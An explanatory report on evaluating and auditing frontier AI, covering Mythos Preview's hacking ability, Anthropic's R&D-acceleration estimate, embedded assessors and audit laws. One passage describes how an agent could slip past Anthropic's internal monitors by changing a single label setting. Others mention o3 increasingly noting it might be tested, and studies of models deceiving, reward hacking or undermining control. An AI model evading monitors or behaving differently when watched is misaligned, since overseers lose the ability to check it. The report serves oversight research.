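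### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model showed "a leap" in finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked the two skills separately against public evidence.

The claim is well supported for exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI attributes some skeptics' earlier view that the two models were equally good partly to tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and partly to benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum score. Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones, from the AI Security Institute, also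 support the claim.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the program also included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. People who search much harder will find more flaws even with an older model, so the rise can't be attributed to Mythos Preview alone.

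One case partly separates the effect of the model from the effect of the extra effort. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools at finding problems. This doesn't settle whether it is better, because curl is only one program and had been checked so thoroughly that there may have been little left to find. A better test would be to give an older model and Mythos Preview the same budget on the same code and count the genuine flaws each one finds.

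Neither result shows whether a general release in April would have led to a wave of attacks. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe, which some people cited, is weak evidence because Mythos Preview was considerably better at writing exploits. Anthropic's restriction also gave defenders time to fix flaws, so the calm that followed doesn't show whether the warning was exaggerated or useful.

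### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster research could produce dangerous models before anyone has prepared for them. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this speedup. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI doing AI research is a plausible cause.

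The public report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR had access to a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

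In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought that the report had understated the acceleration and that the company had plausibly already crossed its threshold. METR's separate assessment for October put progress at about twice its speed from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

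The public wording was defensible because 1.97 is less than 2, but it hid how close the estimate was. The range was 1.3 to 3, so the measurement cannot show which side of the threshold the company is on. Publishing "about 2, and possibly more" would have informed readers much better. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the company has crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had crossed it, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

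This case compares one estimate with a later, better-informed one, not with an outcome. Some of the difference could also be real, because research may have sped up between July and October. Outsiders can't check METR's figure properly either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

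Outside review still made a difference. METR had also reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report, and wrote in May that it expected the company to revise the public version (METR, 2026). METR couldn't have discovered how close the August estimate was to the threshold without access to the private report.

### Who checks the tools?

These cases all involve tests of the most advanced models. Governments and international bodies have also published many simpler tools for assessing AI, such as questionnaires, guides and software for measuring bias. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) surveyed such tools from six continents for the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group. They found that some of the tools recommended measurement methods that were unsuitable or taken out of context. They call some of these uses "off-label," the term for prescribing a drug for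 a condition it wasn't approved to treat.

Kaye and Dixon warned that such tools could create false confidence, especially when they produce a score. A single number looks easy to interpret even if the method behind it doesn't suit the system. They recommended that publishers document each tool, have it reviewed and audited, and look for conflicts of interest before putting it into official guidance.

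Since then, some developers and evaluators have begun to publish such checks. OpenAI has published the errors in its forecasts, including the 21-fold miss, and METR has published criticism of a company's risk report. But the practice is still not widespread. Many of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed in 2025 lacked evidence of construct validity. Canada's scoring questionnaire, one of the tools in the 2023 survey, still makes a project look safer when officials don't know an answer.

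## Who should build and run the tools?

A developer, a government body or an independent assessor could run the tests and build the risk models. The developer has all the evidence but also a strong interest in a reassuring result. A government body answers to the public but has only the access that a law or an agreement provides. An independent assessor may judge the risks well but have no power to act on its findings.

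| | Developer | Government body | Independent assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Complete | Depends on the law or the developer's consent | Depends on a contract |
| Skill | Knows the model best, but may know little about crime or biology | Can combine testing with secret intelligence about attackers | Often excellent, but very few people |
| Cost | The developer pays | Taxpayers pay | The developer or donors pay |
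| Speed | Can test during training | Can be fast, but officials may sit on the results | Slow to set up, faster once inside |
| Conflict of interest | Profits from release | May want its own country's companies to win | May need the developer's money, access or goodwill |

### Developers

California's law relies mainly on developers because they hold much of the expertise, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer. The law trusts them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and gives government bodies power to check what they say. The report finds that the system for checking is unfinished, and that California still has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

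The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for outside verification, California may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems likely, because an official who has only a company's summary can notice a missing report much more easily than a badly run test.

Complete access doesn't guarantee good judgment either, as OpenAI's handling of the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in showed.

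Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted the developer to build at least a basic risk model, and outsiders to challenge or extend it using their own information. In the hacking case, the developer knows how often its filters fail, while police and insurers probably know more about how many gangs there are.

### Government bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but their work also included promoting European AI. The European Commission offered outside contractors about €9 million to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models.

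The British institute therefore has long experience of testing but no power to demand a model, while the AI Office has that power but much less experience. Money alone won't help the AI Office catch up quickly, since building a single practice network can take months.

A government can use secret information about real attackers, but secrecy makes its work hard to check. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* criticizes the American process for reviewing advanced models because the government hasn't published it. The article suggests keeping the red-teaming tests classified while publishing the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review. Developers would at least know whether the process applied to them.

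### Independent assessors

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce risk. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits before release would help. But the survey assumed that each measure would be required by law, carried out well and overseen by competent regulators. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry.

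*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in practice, outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking that would remain reliable even if someone tried to deceive the auditor.

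### What an assessor can see from inside

In an embedded assessment, a developer gives outsiders much the same access as employees to its systems, staff and documents, usually in its own offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model isn't enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, the danger depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model, and a model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work, but the Hugging Face break-in supports at least the first two reasons.

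*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the research organization GovAI and elsewhere, gives the most detailed plan. It describes a trial in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The monitors covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and an agent could avoid them by changing a single setting that controlled the label. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know the company's infrastructure. It also found a bug that left some helper agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed that bug in less than a day.

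An outsider could have sent the model a million questions without finding either flaw.

Embedded assessors can also test copies of a model saved during training. During one part of o3's training at OpenAI, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may later stop writing such thoughts but keep the underlying habit, and the finished version would then show no trace of it.

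Much of an embedded assessor's value comes from comparing sources. Suppose the company in the running example says its staff review every alert about a possible break-in. The assessor could trigger an alert, ask the engineer on duty what happened to it, and read last month's log. If the log shows 4,000 alerts and 300 reviews, the company's statement is wrong, even if its managers believe it. A weakness of this method is that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places the assessor can't access.

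Working on site at a company doesn't guarantee investigators access to its models and data. The METR and Redwood Research team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in couldn't query the model involved or directly access OpenAI's infrastructure data.

### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues organize their plan around seven questions that a developer and its assessors should settle before starting. They focus on risks from AI that companies use internally.

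| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, whether models behave as intended | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, permanently | Permanently |
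| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
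| Who hears serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government |

The argument for keeping assessors at an AI company permanently is that its models, tools and safeguards may change soon after a visit ends. The US nuclear regulator already stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps staff at the largest banks all year. But those regulators have legal authority to inspect, whereas AI assessors need the company's permission.

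A permanent presence would also require many assessors. Six at each of 15 companies would be 90 people, and the field has few qualified organizations. Assessors and company staff who share an office for years may also become reluctant to embarrass one another. Charnock et al. suggest rotating assessors, or having their colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings. But with rotation, each new assessor has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

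The hardest question is probably who controls publication. An exit clause would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned that a review had taken place. More companies might then agree to take part, but the public would not see the reports it most needs. Charnock and colleagues mention this option but recommend that assessors keep editorial control. The developer could remove sensitive details, but not findings that merely make it look bad, and the assessors would say whether the removals affected their conclusions.

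Companies also have a legal reason to hesitate to let assessors in. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. An AI company that invites assessors in creates similar evidence against itself, while a competitor that refuses doesn't. A voluntary system therefore puts the more careful company at a disadvantage, which is a good argument for making such assessments compulsory.

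### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

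Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment showed that the right to redact can matter as much as a veto. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's judgment of its significance.

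OpenAI chose four assessors with separate tasks: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published 16 November). They can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The rules also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

Two of the assessors have described their assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

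OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

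Reviewers with a narrow assignment can answer their question thoroughly, but the developer has helped choose that question. For example, a team hired to review alignment tests might never have looked at the package store that the agents used for messages before the Hugging Face break-in.

The European AI Office has opened registration for a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk, and the form asks about people's experience evaluating risks. The office could eventually use its legal powers to support such evaluations, since it can already appoint experts to evaluate a model. But its power to demand technical access may not extend to having evaluators work in a developer's offices or attend its meetings.

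### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have it audited every year for bias by race and sex, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants. The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If the tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment law often treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

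For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

These figures don't show that the rest broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgment, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. An employer that decides its managers still make the real decision can publish nothing and never has to explain why. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing uses no tool, uses an exempt one, or is ignoring the law.

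Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law didn't apply to them. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the system. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and tool vendors, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Enforcement was also weak. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem. When New York State's comptroller reviewed enforcement in 2025, state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

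Illinois should have less trouble with scope when its audits begin in 2028, because the law covers only a few large, easily identified developers. The problems with data and auditors could easily return. The law requires each developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", so the company picks its auditor. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the rules, including those on its own safety framework, which is a different task from estimating risk. If a company's framework calls for hacking tests "where appropriate," the company might pass after running one weak test.

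The state could reduce these problems before 2028 by defining independence, listing the records that auditors must see, and keeping its own register of who must submit a report. New York's experience suggests that without such a register, nobody can tell whether a missing audit was legally required.

### Who pays the assessor?

An assessor who depends on a developer for future work has a reason to soften bad news. The developer may not need to apply pressure if it can choose which assessor's result to publish. Suppose the hacking model should fail, and each of five assessors has an independent 20% chance of passing it by mistake. A developer that hires all five privately and publishes only the best result has a 67% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.8⁵). If a regulator assigned one assessor at random, the chance would be 20%.

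Jackson and colleagues list random assignment among the ideas worth studying. Workshop participants also thought an organization shouldn't audit a developer it has previously sold services to. Financial auditing shows that it can work for companies to pay their own auditors, but financial auditors have professional standards and legal duties that AI assessors mostly lack.

Removing every conflict of interest is unrealistic in such a small field. The Carnegie report on California's law discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and another writer to the state office that receives companies' reports. Banning everyone with past connections would exclude many of the people who understand the subject. It is more practical to require disclosure and a waiting period before people move between AI companies and the bodies that oversee them, though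 both measures depend on readers and employers taking conflicts seriously.

### How much should a risk model reveal?

A good risk model of an attack on hospitals shows which step is hardest for criminals and how much AI helps with it. Criminals could use the same information to decide where to concentrate their effort.

For this reason, workshop participants favored tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. The public might learn that the attack has five steps and that identity checks make the first one harder. A regulator would also see the estimated chance of success at each step, and only a few trusted technical bodies would see the specific software flaws. Participants thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to share than its exact numbers, which can be more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere.

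Secrecy means fewer people can find mistakes. Outsiders can correct SaferAI's count of ransomware groups only because its reasoning is public. Secrecy is much easier to justify for details that would help an attacker carry out a step of an attack than for a guess about how many attackers there are.

People who reveal a danger before anyone has fixed it may also face lawsuits or bad publicity, so workshop participants discussed legal protection for good-faith reports and a neutral body to collect them. NASA runs a reporting system of this kind for aviation, which participants said was set up because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators.

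### Who decides which harms count?

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues that treating AI's harms as risks is a choice with drawbacks. Risk regulation deals poorly with harms that are hard to quantify, and it often gives the public little say. It also tends to focus on making a technology acceptable, when sometimes the better decision is not to use it.

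The worked example shows how a measurement can involve a political choice that is easy to miss. If a regulator counts only money, one attack that costs a bank $10 million is as bad as five that cost small clinics $2 million each, even if patients die at the clinics. To count deaths as well, the regulator has to put a dollar value on a life, and leaving deaths out sets that value at zero. Testing cannot determine what the value should be.

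The tools are still useful despite this objection, because a legislature that wants to protect clinics needs to know which models threaten them. But the objection does mean that assessors should report different kinds of harm separately and leave the weighting to officials whom voters can remove, since neither developers nor nonprofits have that democratic authority.

A body modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) could combine the results of many independent risk models. Workshop participants liked the idea but saw dangers in it. The IPCC works by consensus, which exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. Jackson and colleagues write that its reports have understated the pace of climate change. Governments and companies would have similar reasons to play down the risks of AI. A smaller expert body might work faster but could find it harder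 to win trust or get access to information.

### Could a required tool do harm?

The science is still changing quickly, so a law that prescribes one method could keep it in use after better ones exist. The danger is greatest for rules with fixed thresholds, because they need simple, repeatable risk models, which are the easiest to write into law and leave unrevised. A legislature can avoid much of this by writing into law the duties that should last, such as outside access, publication of errors and independence, and letting a technical body replace the tests as the science changes.

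Compulsory assessment also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. If six embedded assessors cost $3 million a year (an invented figure), that is 0.6% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 30% for one that earns $10 million. The revenue thresholds in California and New York protect small companies from this expense. But a small laboratory can publish a model that helps criminals hack into hospitals, and revenue is a poor measure of that danger. A public institute could test such models at its own expense.
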